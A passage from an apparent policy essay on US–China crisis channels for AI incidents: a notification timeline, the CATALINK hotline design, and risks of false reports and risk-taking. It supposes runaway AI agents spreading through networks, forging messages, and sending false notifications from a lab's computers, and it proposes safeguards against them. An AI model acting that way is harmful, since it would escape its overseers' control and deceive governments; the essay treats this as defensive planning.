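| 12:20 | Lawyers are checking export and sanctions rules | The lab sends a completed template to the American duty office under its advance licence |
| 12:45 | | The duty officer sends the notification, and the Chinese terminal confirms delivery |
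| 13:15 | | Nobody in Beijing has acknowledged it, so the same text goes through the neutral host and the American embassy |
| 13:45 | | The lab publishes a signed notice without details of the flaw |
| 15:00 | The lawyers approve a call to CAISI, but it is 2 a.m. in Washington | A Chinese official asks a scientist on standby about the notification, and the scientist calls an American colleague |
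| 15:30 | | The lab's incident team sends technical details to the payment company |
| 17:00 | Chinese investigators trace the traffic to an American address | The investigators find the same address in the notification |
| 21:00 | The lab reaches an official at CAISI | |
| Wednesday 03:00 | Washington agrees on a message, instructs its embassy and requests a call on the defence telephone link | |
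| 09:00 | The embassy delivers a note to the Chinese foreign ministry | |
| Thursday 03:00 | A written reply to the request for a call is due | |
| Friday 03:00 | The target time for the call runs out | |

Under the layered design, the warning arrives three hours and 45 minutes after the payments start to fail. Today it would take 24 hours by embassy note, or up to 66 hours by telephone if Beijing agreed to the call. In the left-hand column, Chinese investigators also have an American address for 16 hours without an innocent explanation for it, three weeks into a serious dispute.

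In both columns, the lab takes three hours to find the cause. Under today's arrangements, it then takes nine hours for an American official to hear of the problem, six for Washington to decide who should act, and six more for the Chinese ministry to open. All of these delays can happen without ill will on either side. Faster messages would save about 20 hours here, but that would make little difference if the lab took as long to notice the problem as OpenAI did with the Medicare service, which was up to 55 days.

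The comparison makes current arrangements look slightly worse than they are, because a lab could already publish a warning at 12:20. The left-hand column assumes that the lab waits for its lawyers, which seems realistic given that OpenAI wanted to finish investigating before it told Australia. A single company could therefore remove much of the delay without any agreement between governments.

If a Chinese duty officer acknowledged the notification by 13:15, the sender could skip the public notice. This gives Beijing a modest reason to acknowledge, since it might prefer to announce the hospitals' trouble itself. Chinese officials might not believe the warning, but they could check the addresses in it against their own logs.

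### CATALINK and links that survive an attack

The example also assumes that ordinary communications still work. An AI system spreading through the world's networks might disrupt those communications or forge messages. CATALINK, a project the Institute for Security and Technology started in 2019, addresses a similar problem for nuclear-armed states, whose ordinary lines could fail in a war. Nautilus Institute's *Last Chance* (2020) presented an early version, including the device, the network, and the norms and protocols for using them.

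The current design has three components, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The CATALINK Brief* (2026):

1. The Puck is a simple device on which a leader or official writes a text message.
2. The Broker chooses a route for the message.
3. ROCCS, a permanently active global network using several wavelengths, carries the message if other networks are down.

ROCCS would probably be a mesh network, in which many small radio devices pass data from one to the next and route messages around any device that fails. *Strengthening Nuclear Crisis Communications* (Steins, 2025) reports on a November 2024 workshop whose participants recalled that mesh networks helped emergency workers in lower Manhattan after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The participants also suggested adding satellites as relays in case equipment on the ground failed.

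States that distrust each other will also distrust each other's equipment. The Institute for Security and Technology's *About CATALINK* therefore describes a system in which each state would build its own devices from a published design, with parts from suppliers it trusts. Anyone can inspect the prototype code. The designers keep it short and plan to use mathematical proofs to limit errors. Before two leaders could exchange messages, their representatives would have to meet and hand over encryption keys in person, which would make it very difficult for an outsider to pose as either leader.

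The Swiss and German foreign ministries fund the project, but as of May 2026 no state had adopted the system. Its designers say it needs the support of most, and ideally all, nuclear-armed states to become a global hotline, although a smaller group could still benefit. The workshop advised the American institute to bring in engineers from Russia and China.

An AI incident channel could copy the open design and the exchange of keys without waiting for the global network, though both require preparation. Governments that have stopped meeting will find it hard to hand over keys, so they would have to exchange enough spare keys beforehand to last through a long rupture. ROCCS itself may be less suited to a rupture, because states would own and maintain it jointly. The American and Russian weapons laboratories stopped their joint work within a few years of Russia's annexation of Crimea, whereas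 the two risk reduction centres, each run by its own government, kept testing their links.

CATALINK's simple design is also worth copying. Steins mentions that the American risk reduction centre is adding AI tools to its systems to monitor threats and improve translation. That may be sensible for treaty notices, but people using a line that has to work during an AI failure should not need an AI model to read its messages.

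### False reports, leaked secrets and risk-taking

Keys exchanged in person protect against forged messages but not against a lying sender. A government could launch a cyberattack, then send a notification that blames a malfunction, hoping to delay retaliation. A notification should therefore not oblige the receiver to do anything, including hold back its defences. The receiver can test part of the message by checking whether the signs it describes match the logs and whether its advice stops the damage. But an attacker could supply accurate signs and advice too, sacrificing one operation to protect another, so a government under attack would have to weigh the notification with its other evidence.

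A runaway AI system with access to a lab's computers might send false notifications. Keeping the signing key on a separate device and requiring two people to approve each message would make that much harder.

Keeping the template short reduces the risk of exposing secrets. The signs it lists are mostly traces the system has already left on the victim's computers, so the sender reveals little that the victim could not find alone. A rival could still learn from the notifications how quickly a lab detects its own failures, and perhaps what kinds of agent it is testing. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025) discusses this trade-off for a network of government AI safety institutes. It suggests that openness by the British and American institutes, which have better access to the leading companies, could serve as a confidence-building measure. That reasoning works best among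 countries that already cooperate. Between rivals, the case for sharing rests on the sender's own interest in avoiding retaliation for an accident.

The objection about risk-taking is harder to answer. Chinese strategists worry that crisis lines let American forces operate more boldly near China, and they could have the same worry about American labs. If a warning makes retaliation less likely, a lab may feel safer running powerful agents with weak containment. Insurance can also encourage risk-taking, so insurers usually leave the customer with part of the loss. Governments could similarly protect only the notification, so that the lab still pays for the damage and answers to regulators. Each government could also publish a yearly count of notifications by lab, which would embarrass a company that sent too many. Labs might then send fewer to keep their counts down, so it would be safer to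 start publishing only after sending notifications had become a habit.

China would gain more from an AI notification than from a call about an American patrol. A patrol call mainly protects the ships sailing close to China's coast, while a warning about a runaway AI agent gives Chinese hospitals and power companies time to disconnect. American networks would get the same benefit when a Chinese system failed. Nobody has measured whether incident lines make labs or governments more reckless, but any such effect would probably be small next to the commercial pressure on labs to test and release new systems quickly.
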